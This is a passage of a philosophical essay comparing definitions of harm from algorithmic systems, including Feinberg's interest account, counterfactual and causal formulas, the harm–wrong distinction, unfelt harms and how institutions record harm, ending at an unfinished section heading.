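The best-known account comes from Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher who wanted to establish which conduct the state may punish. His essay *Harm and Self-Interest* starts from the idea that people suffer harm when somebody invades one of their interests. People have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Feinberg uses "welfare interests" for things that almost any plan of life requires, such as health and enough money, and "ulterior interests" for long-term aims, such as raising a family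 or building a dream house. The help Dobbs needed to eat and get out of bed served a welfare interest, and going to church was probably an ulterior one.

Wanting something is not enough to give a person a stake in it. Feinberg thinks a defeat disappoints a football fan with no money on the match but does not harm the fan, however badly he or she wanted the team to win. He also thinks that someone who maims a child harms the child's loving parents, because the child's well-being has become one of their own interests. But a stranger who is upset at seeing a driver knock somebody down has not, in his view, been harmed. By this test, Angela Lipps's family may have been harmed when police jailed her, but newspaper readers who found her story distressing were not. Read literally, the lived-experience definition counts those readers as harmed too, since their distress also results from the use of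 the software.

Feinberg rejected suffering as the test of harm. Henberg gives two reasons in *Taming the Beast*, a 1985 review of Feinberg's *Harm to Others*. Unusually sensitive people can suffer from conduct that nobody should forbid, and people can lose their reputation without knowing it. Feinberg therefore treated harms as setbacks that an outsider can establish. This makes sense for criminal law, because a state that punished whatever upset somebody would be intolerable. Shelby and colleagues were writing for product teams, for whom listing too many things to check is a smaller mistake than listing too few.

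In practice, Feinberg's account also relies on what people say about their own lives. He holds that people have a stake in their ulterior goals because they want them, so their interests would change if their wants did. Nobody could tell how badly the cut set back Dobbs's interests without finding out what she wanted to do with her days. Henberg explains that Feinberg judges the degree of harm by its effect on a person's whole network of interests, which makes it even harder for an outsider to assess.

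### Worse off than what?

A setback implies a comparison. Feinberg compares how people fare with how they would have fared if the other party had not acted as it did. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, contrasts it with a historical test of whether people are worse off than they were before.

In one of Feinberg's examples, a kidnapper detains a model so that she misses the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thinks she is no worse off than she was the day before, but she is a million dollars poorer than she would have been. Similarly, someone refused a loan or a job is no worse off than before, but worse off than if they had been accepted. If harm meant only losing what one already had, it would exclude much of what Shelby and colleagues call allocative harm.

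The counterfactual test has a problem when something as bad or worse would have happened anyway. Suppose a careless taxi driver has an accident on the way to the airport. The passenger breaks a leg and misses a flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The passenger is better off because of the accident, so by the counterfactual test the driver did no harm. Feinberg admitted that common sense disagrees. He replied that the driver did harm the passenger, because the passenger was worse off than without the accident for the short time before the plane crashed. Perry objects that nothing in the counterfactual test justifies limiting the comparison to that short time.

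This is the pre-emption problem, and it also arises in law. Perry cites a Wisconsin case from 1927 in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house, although either fire alone would have destroyed it. Anyone who started one of the fires could say that it made no difference. Perry concludes that to harm someone is to make them worse off than they were before, but that courts should often calculate compensation by asking what would otherwise have happened.

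Operators could use the same defence. Suppose a witness in Fargo had also wrongly identified Lipps, though nothing in the record suggests this, and the detective would have requested the same warrant on the same day without the software. The false match would then have made no difference to her, so under the simple counterfactual test it would not have harmed her. This is strange, because a second piece of bad evidence would weaken her complaint about the first.

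The lived-experience definition seems to avoid the problem because it makes no comparison. Six months in jail are adverse whatever else might have happened. This is what Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* calls a non-comparative harm, one that consists in the presence of ill-being. Unruh argues that neither comparative nor non-comparative accounts cover every harm, and proposes an account that includes both non-comparative harms and losses of well-being over time. But Shelby and colleagues also require that the experience result from the system's use. If the test for that is whether Lipps would have gone to jail without the match, the imaginary witness raises the same problem.

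### Counterfactual harm, with numbers

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparison into a formula so that software could account for harm before acting. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The numbers below are for 100 patients.

| | Recover with or without the drug | Recover because of the drug | Die because of the drug | Die with or without the drug | Total recoveries |
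|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Drug A | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

An algorithm that considers only recovery rates has no reason to prefer either drug. But everyone who dies on Drug A would have died anyway, while Drug B kills ten people who would have recovered if their doctors had left them alone. Richens and colleagues think doctors would favour Drug A for this reason. They define the harm that an action did to a person, once the outcome is known, as

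*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*(*ā*) = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

- *h* is the amount of harm.
- *a* is the action taken, and *ā* (the letter with a bar) is the default action used for comparison.
- *x* stands for circumstances that the action does not affect, such as the patient's medical history.
- *y* is the actual outcome, *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome the person would have had under the default action, and *y′* is one possible value of it.
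- *P* is the probability of that value, given everything known about what actually happened (the part after the vertical line).
- *U* is how good a result is for the person.
- Σ means adding up over all possible values of *y′*, and max{0, …} means that only losses count.

In the example, let recovery be worth 1, death be worth 0, and the default be no treatment. Twenty patients die on Drug B, and ten of them would have recovered without it. If nothing distinguishes those ten from the other ten, each death has a 0.5 probability of being due to the drug, so the formula gives a harm of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 for each. The total harm is 10, or 0.1 per patient treated. Drug A's harm is zero. A matching formula for benefit gives 0.4 per patient for Drug B and 0.3 for Drug A, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

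A clinical trial alone would not show whether a drug kills patients who would have lived without it. If 50 in 100 patients recover without the drug and 80 in 100 recover with it, the drug might be killing no such patients, or as many as 20 in 100. To find out, we need to know how the drug works. The families of the 20 who die after taking it could not tell from their own experience whether the drug was responsible.

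Measuring harm as a number also lets an operator reduce it in advance. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had derived from clinical trials. They calculated that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect on symptoms by only 2%. They did not test this on new patients.

Whether an action counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with. If Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that she might have given to Bob, Richens and colleagues say she has not harmed him, because keeping them is the default. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, so keeping them harms him. In Arkansas, Dobbs's 32 hours of care a week harmed her if the default was 56 hours, but benefited her if the default was no state care at all. The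 formula works equally well with either default, so people have to argue on other grounds about which one is right.

For cases of pre-emption, they offer a more complicated version that counts only some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have. Eve didn't actually rob anyone, so they keep that fact fixed and ask how Bob would have fared if Alice hadn't robbed him. He would still have his property, so Alice harmed him.

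### A causal definition

Beckers and colleagues make this step part of the definition. In an example they take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not in fact kill anyone, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

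They say that an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse.

Beckers and colleagues use a level of well-being as the default, whereas Richens and colleagues use an action. The difference matters when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm because the doctor did what the default required. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. They also imagine a hospital whose software is better than humans at finding brain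 tumours but misses one that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human would have done. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy available, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. An operator that could always use its own policy as the default could very easily avoid being counted as harming people, which seems a good reason to prefer a default level of well-being.

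Whoever chooses which alternatives to include also has much influence over whether a harm counts as strict. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The human driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away, so the software steers into the safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer programmed only two options, to hit the fence or to do nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. On the manufacturer's model, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob thinks the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. His objection to the manufacturer's model resembles Green and Viljoen's complaint about computer scientists who treat the world outside the algorithm as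 fixed.

Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. They add that it is too hard to compute except in simple models, so it would not work for their drug example, in which the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general but expect most real disputes to involve only a few variables. In their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they extend the definition to amounts of harm and argue that when an action puts many people at risk, it is not always right to multiply each person's harm by its probability and add up the results.

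The philosopher Alastair Norcross takes roughly the view that there are no facts about harm, only comparisons. An act can lead to a worse world than one alternative and a better world than another, but no act really harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account against this view. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about the default, as long as the definition makes clear what they disagree about. The lived-experience definition does not need a default. This helps someone like Dobbs, who does not have to establish how much care she was entitled to before what the cut did to her can count as harm.

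### Harms and wrongs

Harm can be defined without reference to whether anybody acted badly. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm do not define harm, and that the literature often treats harms and wrongs as the same thing. They report no count to support the claim about definitions, but they are right that harms and wrongs are different. A wrong is unjust treatment. If someone starts a fight and the victim injures them in self-defence, the attacker has been harmed but not wronged.

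Their algorithmic example of harm without wrong is a layoff. A company uses an automated system to help decide whom to dismiss, and the system justifiably picks one employee. The employee may lose a great deal, but nobody has treated them unjustly. Similarly, when medical software predicts the best dose of radiation for a cancer patient, the treatment damages the patient's body even if everyone has acted properly.

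They also describe the reverse case, in which a jobseeker applies to two firms. Company A's algorithm rejects him because he belongs to a protected group. Company B offers him a job, which he gladly accepts. He dislikes Company A and would have refused an offer from it, so the rejection did not set back his interests as he sees them, but the company still wronged him by discriminating. The example could easily be changed to avoid two minor objections, that he did apply to Company A and that a second offer is useful when negotiating a salary.

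The distinction between harms and wrongs affects what an operator owes people. Diberardino and colleagues cite John Banja's point that a harm does not always oblige somebody to make reparation. A wrong gives the victim a stronger claim, so they worry that researchers who call everything "harm" understate the duties of companies and regulators. They advise developers not to build a system if they can reasonably foresee that it will wrong people, and otherwise to try to reduce foreseeable systematic harms. This advice is sensible but requires agreement about what is unjust. They adopt Feinberg's criterion that the conduct is "morally indefensible", and a company and the employees it has dismissed may well disagree about whether a layoff meets it. Diberardino and colleagues recommend considering the context and consulting a wide range of affected people. For example, a cut finger in a kitchen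 is usually just a harm, but it looks more like a wrong if the employer runs a dangerous workplace.

They are less fair to Nathalie Smuha, and to Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, whom they accuse of confusing harms with wrongs by defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to interests. Feinberg did something similar when writing about law. In the analysis Perry quotes, A harms B in the legally relevant sense only if A is at fault, has no excuse or justification, and violates B's right. Perry argues that these conditions don't belong in a definition of harm, since someone who damages another person's interests has harmed them with or without fault. That supports keeping harms and wrongs apart, but a writer who combines them is following Feinberg's legal definition rather than overlooking it.

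The lived-experience definition counts both the layoff and the lawful refusal of a loan as harms. The accompanying taxonomy is less neutral about blame, because Shelby and colleagues describe representational harm as reinforcing the subordination of social groups, which is an injustice. Under the definition, whether the rejected jobseeker has been harmed may also depend on whether he finds out why Company A turned him down and feels humiliated. This is odd, because the company's conduct and his career are the same either way.

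### Mass injury without a culprit

The definitions so far begin with what happens to an individual, but criminologists who study "social harm" begin with an injury to a whole population and ask which institutions produced it. They object that mainstream criminology looks for an offender, an intention and an immediate cause, when many serious injuries build up over years without any of these. Some want to leave criminology and found a discipline called zemiology, the study of harm.

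*Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to three cases. One was in Michigan, which replaced an old computer system and 400 employees with MiDAS, an automated system for reviewing unemployment claims, in October 2013 as part of an austerity budget. MiDAS classified twice as many applications as fraudulent as the manual process had, and an estimated 85% of its fraud findings were wrong. The state seized people's tax refunds and part of their wages, and some people lost their homes.

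Applying Feinberg's test to each of these people could give the right verdict, but it would leave out how their cases affected each other. There were so many accusations that the state lacked the resources to hear the appeals promptly, so people waited much longer for redress. The surge of appeals in Arkansas fits well with Malik and colleagues' view that algorithms may change how harms arise, how far they spread and who suffers them more than which harms arise.

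The approach is less helpful for deciding whether any harm has occurred. The second case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a major American share index fell by 9% within 20 minutes and then recovered most of the loss, as trading algorithms reacted to one another faster than any human could intervene. Malik and colleagues say that the losses were limited and that some investors might not have noticed until it was over, but they are mainly interested in the damage such a crash could do. The third is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook users' data to target political advertising in 2016. It is unclear whether this changed many votes, or any, but Malik and colleagues regard even the threat of manipulation as harmful to people's autonomy. The lived-experience definition leaves out risks that never materialise. This seems the better way to use the word "harm", because otherwise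 any fragile system has already harmed everybody who depends on it.

### Five cases compared

The following table applies each definition to five cases. The column on setbacks uses Feinberg's counterfactual test without his legal conditions about fault. The second and fifth cases are hypothetical variants of real events.

| Case | Lived experience | Setback to interests | Counterfactual harm | Causal definition | Wrong | Social harm |
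|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B kills ten patients who would have recovered | Yes, but nobody can tell which ten | Yes | Yes, 0.1 per patient | Yes | If choosing Drug B was indefensible | If it happens on a large scale |
| A false match sends Lipps to jail, but a mistaken witness would have had the same effect | Yes | No | Only in the more complicated version | Yes | If relying on the match was indefensible | As part of a pattern |
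| A company justifiably lays off an employee | Yes | Yes | If the default is to keep the employee | If the default is having the job | No | As part of mass layoffs |
| An algorithm discriminates against an applicant who would have refused the job and never finds out | No | No | No | No | Yes | As part of a pattern |
| An automatic order sells an investor's shares at a loss in the flash crash, and the investor never notices | Only if experience includes unnoticed events | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not obviously | Yes |

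The lived-experience definition does best in the case of Lipps. She knows that she was in jail, and that remains true even if an operator describes another way she might have ended up there. The definition also counts her fear as a harm in itself, whereas on Feinberg's account fear matters only if it impedes one of her interests.

The lived-experience definition works worst when the people affected cannot tell what a system did to them, as with the investor and the ten patients. It also does not cover an injustice that affects no one's life. It is also weak as a guide to choosing between two systems. Suppose a state's caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to 300 people a year, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 100. The definition correctly implies that the algorithm would harm those 100 people. But an official deciding whether to adopt it also needs to know that it would wrongly refuse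 200 fewer people than the caseworkers do, and would not learn this from complaints about the algorithm.

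## Which harms does the definition miss, and can people be harmed without knowing it?

The lived-experience definition seems to imply that people can't be harmed by something they never notice, because an unnoticed adverse experience sounds like a contradiction. If that were true, operators could avoid harming people by making sure they never found out what a system had done to them. This is a serious problem for the definition, because many algorithmic systems work out of sight of the people they affect.

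### Losses that nobody feels

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, rejects the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you while asking whether dying is bad for the person who dies. Dead people feel nothing, so death can be bad for them only if things can be bad for people who don't feel them. Nagel points out that anyone who denies this would have to say that a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him, or when people who are polite to his face ridicule him behind his back, as long as he does not suffer as a result. In a longer version of the essay, Nagel adds that people who find out about a betrayal are upset because something bad has already happened to them, so their distress can't be what makes the betrayal bad.

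Another of Nagel's examples is an intelligent adult who has a brain injury that reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. A carer meets all his needs, and he does not mind his condition. Nagel thinks that the man has suffered a catastrophe, and that we can see it only by comparing him with the person he was and the person he could have been by now.

Someone who believes that only experiences can be good or bad might reject the example of the betrayed man but accept that of the injured man, who has missed years of friendship and work that he would have experienced. An unfelt loss can be a loss *of* experiences, which suggests a way to count some unfelt losses as harms while still holding that harm is about experience.

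Shelby and colleagues count it as a lost opportunity when advertisers target housing advertisements by race, because people from minorities then have fewer homes to choose from. They cite a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. A renter excluded this way sees a different advertisement and has no reason to suspect the exclusion.

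If she ends up in a flat two hours from her job and hates the journey, she has an adverse experience because of the advertising system, even if she blames the housing market. But if she finds a flat she likes, and would have liked the advertised one more, she has no adverse experience, and her case is much closer to Nagel's.

Diberardino and colleagues discuss a hospital algorithm for assigning extra care that was biased against Black patients because it used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Patients who missed out on the extra care may well have felt worse than they needed to, but they could not have felt that an algorithm had passed them over.

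### A narrow and a broad reading of "experience"

On a narrow reading, an experience is something a person feels or notices, such as pain or embarrassment. On a broad reading, it is anything that happens to a person and affects how well their life goes, including the loss of things they never knew about. Most of the cases people complain about count as experiences on both readings, but many hidden ones count only on the broad reading.

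| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A voice assistant keeps misunderstanding its owner, who gets annoyed | Harm | Harm |
| A renter never sees an advertisement and so has a long commute that she hates | Harm, though she does not know the cause | Harm |
| A renter never sees an advertisement for a flat she would have preferred to the one she likes | No harm | Harm |
| Staff who review voice recordings secretly laugh at a customer's | No harm | Harm, if Nagel is right |
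| An online shop charges one customer more than others for the same product, and he never finds out | Harm only if he feels the lack of the money | Harm |
| A company builds a biased hiring model and never uses it | No harm | No harm |

Shelby and colleagues do not choose between these readings. They describe the alienation that a poorly performing system can cause in terms of feelings such as disappointment and anger. But they also list charging people different prices, which customers can't detect unless they know what others pay, and assigning people to social groups without their knowledge. These make much more sense on the broad reading.

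The narrow reading has the advantage that people usually know what they feel. But if an auditor writes to the contented renter about the advertisement and she becomes angry, then on the narrow reading her harm began with the auditor's letter. An operator that wanted to do less harm would therefore have a reason to keep its records secret. This seems a decisive objection to using the narrow reading alone.

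The broad reading avoids this result, but it requires a comparison, because missing an advertisement is bad only compared with what would have happened if the person had seen it. On that reading, the definition loses one of its main advantages over counterfactual accounts of harm, which is that it can be applied without a default for comparison.

The comparison can be hard to make. Suppose an advertiser hides a flat from 1,000 people. Fifty of them would have enquired about it, and one of those 50 would have got it. If the harm is losing the flat, the advertiser harmed one person, and nobody can find out who. If the harm is losing a chance, each of the 50 lost, on average, a 1 in 50 chance of getting the flat. One could even say that all 1,000 lost something, since any of them might have become interested.

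Nagel saw a similar difficulty and did not resolve it. People generally regard Keats's death in his twenties as tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82, although both men lost whatever years they might still have had. Nagel accepts that we need some limit on "how possible a possibility must be" before missing it counts as a misfortune. For the flat, it seems reasonable to stop at the 50 who would have enquired, but the definition doesn't require this.

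The broad reading also weakens the link between harm and testimony. If lived experience is what people know from their own position, a loss they don't know about is a strange example of it. Read this way, the definition is close to Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to interests, except in how it treats fear and pain.

### Harms before deployment and beyond any one person

Shelby and colleagues list harms in AI's supply chains, but neither reading covers them. A miner who breathes in dust, or a worker who watches violent videos all day to label them for a content filter, plainly has an adverse experience. The definition excludes these experiences only because it is limited to "deployment and operation".

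Some mining and labelling arguably counts as part of a system's operation, since a company that runs a filter needs new hardware and freshly labelled examples. But if the company cancels the filter before launch, a worker who labelled videos for it has still watched them. Whether the work harmed this person can't sensibly depend on a later decision about the product. It would be better to change the definition than to stretch the word "operation".

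Damage to nature counts as harm under the definition only if someone or something experiences it. The definition does not mention human beings, so it could apply to animals that can suffer, such as a dog injured by a driverless car, but not to a river or a forest, which experience nothing. Shelby and colleagues partly describe ecological harm in terms of the "ready availability and viability of environmental resources", and a resource has to be useful to somebody. The definition can therefore still cover environmental damage that leaves people worse off, such as a data centre depleting a town's water supply. Anyone who thinks that destroying a remote wetland is bad in itself needs another concept to describe that harm.

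Some harms to society are also hard to see in any one person's experience. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) begins with Bill Baine, whose unemployment benefits stopped when the facial identification service ID.me failed to recognise him. He tried to get a video appointment, but for weeks the screen showed the same waiting time of 2 hours and 47 minutes. The number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Officials presumed that some of those who stopped receiving benefits were fraudsters, and it is unclear how many were people like Baine.

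His months without money are an adverse experience on any reading. Thomas and Bartolo argue that there were also other harms, including a loss of trust in public services that affects people who never used ID.me. They compare such effects to air pollution. Each release of waste from a chemical plant may do little harm by itself, and the people breathing it may not know it is there or be able to connect it to their asthma. Similarly, surveillance may make a whole population less willing to protest, including people who never notice that they have become more careful.

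Under the broad reading, much of this can count as many small effects on many lives. Shelby and colleagues describe social system harms as "often indirectly felt", which implies that somebody eventually feels them. However, Thomas and Bartolo warn that thinking about individuals limits which solutions people consider. They cite research on why Western leaders were slow to accept that covid spreads through the air. One explanation was that handwashing fits the idea of individual responsibility, but cleaning the air in shared buildings does not. A company that looks only for individual experiences may likewise offer Baine a better helpline and never ask whether a benefits office should depend on facial identification.

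Some information about groups also can't be reduced to information about their members. Anonymous data from exercise apps have revealed where military personnel train, even if no single soldier's run gave the location away. A soldier who protects his own data is no safer if the rest of his unit doesn't protect theirs. On the broad reading, this exposure harms him if something happens to him as a result, but until then it is a risk, which the definition leaves out.

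### Distress that may not be harm

Another objection is that people can feel bad without being harmed. Feinberg used "hurts" and "offences" for unpleasant states such as passing pains and disgust. As Diberardino and colleagues explain, he thought that something undesirable is harmful "only when its presence is sufficient to impede an interest". A brief headache, for example, is a hurt that becomes a harm if it makes somebody miss an exam.

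Diberardino and colleagues add that an offence is harmful only if it is reasonable to take offence. Whether it is reasonable depends on how long the cause lasts, how easily one can escape it, whether one sought it out, and whether the reaction is visceral or reflective. By these criteria, a disgusting picture that a user can scroll past is probably not a harm. Maternity advertisements that keep appearing after a miscarriage are a better candidate, since the person didn't seek them out and can't make them stop.

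Feinberg's test is less convincing for suffering that is intense but brief. Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient a mistaken diagnosis of terminal cancer, and a doctor corrects it an hour later. Her health, job and plans are unchanged, but most people would say the software harmed her. Feinberg could plausibly reply that everybody has an interest in not being terrified, but then his account would depend on how things feel after all.

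People can also have a stake in unusual things. Someone who has built his evenings around a music app's recommendations may be distraught when the company changes its algorithm. Diberardino and colleagues think it can be hard to say whether setting back such an interest harms anyone, and that harms of this kind are less urgent for designers. The lived-experience definition counts his distress as a harm. I think that is right, but it doesn't follow that the company must change the algorithm back, because how bad a harm is and what anyone owes the person are separate questions.

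Adaptive preferences cause the opposite problem, because people may no longer mind a real loss. The philosopher Hugh Breakey describes them as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by lowering their desires to match what is possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the social theorist Jon Elster compared one form of this to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and persuades himself they are sour. Elster thought this happens unconsciously, to reduce the pain of wanting something out of reach.

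Two years after the state cut her home care, a woman in Arkansas might no longer want to leave the house and might tell a visitor she is fine. The harm from losing her outings has then ended on the narrow reading, but it continues on the broad reading because her life is still emptier than it would have been without the cut. The answer is mixed on Feinberg's account, because she still has a welfare interest in being able to move around, but her longer-term aims have changed along with her wishes.

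The broad reading seems right here, but it lets an outsider overrule what she says about her own life. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised this way of thinking about disability because it makes disabled people who say they are content too easy to dismiss. Breakey notes that few writers are willing to disregard adaptive preferences altogether. Offering the woman the hours back would partly test whether she has merely adapted. If she soon starts going out again, her earlier answer was a poor guide to what she had lost. If she declines, the visitor has much less reason to insist that she is worse off.

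### Why experience needs interpretation

People can be sure that something bad has happened to them and still lack the words for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this "hermeneutical injustice", in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their experience. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept making unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she struggled to explain why she had left, and the authorities turned her down. Other women recognised her experience from their own lives, and the group that formed around her case named it "sexual harassment".

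Wood's experience was adverse before it had a name, so Fricker's account is compatible with the lived-experience definition. It also shows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one was harmed. Fricker holds that a gap in shared concepts is an injustice only if it arises because a group was excluded from making them, but some other philosophers reject this condition.

People may not recognize that an algorithmic system has harmed them because they lack a concept for the harm or don't know that it happened. The renter knows what housing discrimination is but not that it has happened to her. A performer whose videos a platform quietly shows to fewer people may at first have neither the concept nor the knowledge that it is happening. The term "shadow banning" gave performers a way to describe what they suspected, but they can apply it wrongly, since a video may have few viewers because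 few people like it.

Scott (1991), in *The Evidence of Experience*, goes further and denies that experience can be the foundation of an explanation. Scott mainly criticises historians who recover the lives of people whom earlier histories ignored. These historians tend to treat a person's own account as indisputable evidence and to take categories such as "homosexual" or "woman" for granted. Scott thinks they should ask where these categories came from and how they shaped what people experienced.

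The main example is a memoir by the novelist Samuel Delany, who describes entering a crowded gay bathhouse in New York in 1963 and realising that there were millions of men like him. Scott prefers to read this as Delany replacing one interpretation of his life with another, although it is natural to read it as the discovery of a fact that society had hidden. Delany himself writes that the words "black" and "gay" did not yet have their later meanings.

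If Scott is right, testimony about algorithmic harm has two limits. First, it can reveal that repressive mechanisms exist "but not their inner workings or logics", in Scott's words. For example, Angela Lipps can describe what jail was like, but she can't explain why a police department would treat a software match as grounds for a warrant. Second, the system may supply the categories people use to understand themselves. Shelby and colleagues cite research suggesting that recommended content can change people's identities, in some cases towards white supremacy or disordered eating. People changed in this way might sincerely report that the system helped them discover who they are.

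Scott claims, more ambitiously, that experience is itself "a linguistic event" that does not happen outside established meanings. This is hard to believe of physical suffering. Bed sores hurt whatever concepts the patient has, although she needs concepts to see them as neglect rather than bad luck. *In Defense of Experience* (2014), a direct reply to Scott, also objects to this claim. It argues that one can study experience without treating it as a foundation, and that feminists need it to contest sexist ideas. Scott does not want to abandon the word either, only to stop treating experience as the end of an inquiry.

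### The standpoint theorists' reply

Standpoint theorists can accept most of this. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, says that the lives of marginalised people are the "grounds" of knowledge but not its foundations. They provide the questions, but the answers often lie in what policymakers and other powerful people believe and do. In the Arkansas litigation, for example, people with cerebral palsy could see that they were getting too few hours, which was the right starting point for questions, but the cause was a software vendor's coding error that none of them could have seen from home.

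Harding also explains why researchers should start there. Scientific methods are fairly good at removing assumptions on which researchers differ, because somebody else will repeat the work and get a different result, but they don't help identify assumptions that all the researchers share. If everyone who tests a voice assistant speaks in much the same way, more careful testing by the same people won't reveal that it fails for others.

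In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) argues that the likely reliability of a group's knowledge about a particular subject is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on the conditions in which the group acquired that knowledge. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist has held that oppressed people automatically know better, though critics often suppose they do. For example, a benefits claimant may be an excellent source on how a cut affected her week without knowing much about how the software calculated it.

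Standpoint theorists disagree about who gets to interpret the experience. In *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, Milanovich (2025) defends the traditional view that people have to achieve a standpoint through critical reflection. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects that in practice this means coming to agree with people who have doctorates in the humanities. He would define a group's standpoint as whatever most of its members would vote for. Milanovich replies that this gives up the theory's critical purpose, because society has shaped the majority's beliefs too.

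Hidden algorithmic harms support Milanovich's view. If the 1,000 people who never saw the flat voted on whether anyone had discriminated against them, most would presumably say no, because they don't know it happened. But Bright's worry is reasonable in cases like the Arkansas woman's, where an expert might be too quick to explain away what she says.

### The most defensible reading

The best version of the definition is a qualified form of the broad reading. A deployed system harms people if it causes or prevents something in their lives that they mind, or would have good reason to mind if they understood it. This includes the patient's hour of terror and the renter's lost flat, even if she never hears of it. The phrase "good reason" is necessary because people can adapt to a loss. It is also necessary because, if Nagel is right, a betrayal is already bad before people learn of it, and that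 is why they would mind it.

On this reading, testimony is the best evidence of what a felt harm was like but weaker evidence of its cause. For hidden losses, investigators have to rely on records and comparisons between groups. This reading answers Scott's objection, since nobody has to treat experience as self-explanatory. It also largely answers the objection that people can be harmed without feeling it, but it makes the definition less distinctive, because we have to think about people's interests, much as Feinberg did, to decide what they have good reason to mind.

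The objection about supply chains still holds, because the word "deployment" limits the definition however "experience" is read. Shelby and colleagues could meet this objection by defining harm as a result of a system's "development or use", a phrase from their own description of cultural harm. The definition would still exclude damage to a river that affects no person or animal, and a breakdown of public trust to the extent that it makes nobody's life worse. The problem of comparison also remains, because a regulator counting the people harmed by the hidden advertisement could defend an answer of one, 50 or 1,000 without misreading the definition.

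## How does an experience of harm get noticed, believed and recorded?

A regulator can count the people harmed by a hidden advertisement only if somebody has kept records of who saw what. Most harm is easier to notice, but before it is recorded, the person harmed has to connect a bad experience with a system, someone with authority has to believe them, and an institution needs a category for it. Time, money, contacts and an audience help at each step.

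### Turning harms into "impacts"

Institutions rarely record harm as people experience it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), distinguish harms, which people suffer in their particular circumstances, from "impacts", the standardised measures that institutions use to represent those harms. An impact assessment is a report that estimates a project's effects, usually by comparing them with what would happen without the project. For example, an environmental assessment of a factory estimates how much extra pollution a river will contain, but not the resulting illnesses or the loss of a place to swim, which are a large part of why people object to the pollution.

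The impact an assessment measures can be far removed from the harm people experience. In 2018 Facebook had a consultancy assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya refugees to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants listed an impact on the right to security: Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, they did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook did remove pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, partly because of the assessment, so a measure remote from the harm can still lead to action.

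A poor measure can also do harm itself. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The model behind it predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Both are responses to suspected abuse rather than direct measures of abuse. Metcalf and colleagues cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who objects that such a model can miss abuse that no agency responded to, and that it builds any prejudice in the agencies' past decisions into its predictions about families.

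Metcalf and colleagues argue that power operates mainly through decisions about which measures to use and who judges the result. An assessment makes an organisation accountable only if it goes to a body that can demand changes. Facebook commissioned its own assessment and decided for itself how to respond. Metcalf and colleagues also argue that the people who suffer most are the least likely to appear in the measurements, as researchers have documented for pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

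They identify a further difficulty, which they call the "assessor's regress". Checking whether an assessment has found all the harms requires a list of them, which the assessment was supposed to provide. They think the regress ends only when regulators, developers, outside researchers and affected people agree that the assessment covers enough. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop looking, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, since all of these groups may have overlooked the same harm.

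### Who is believed

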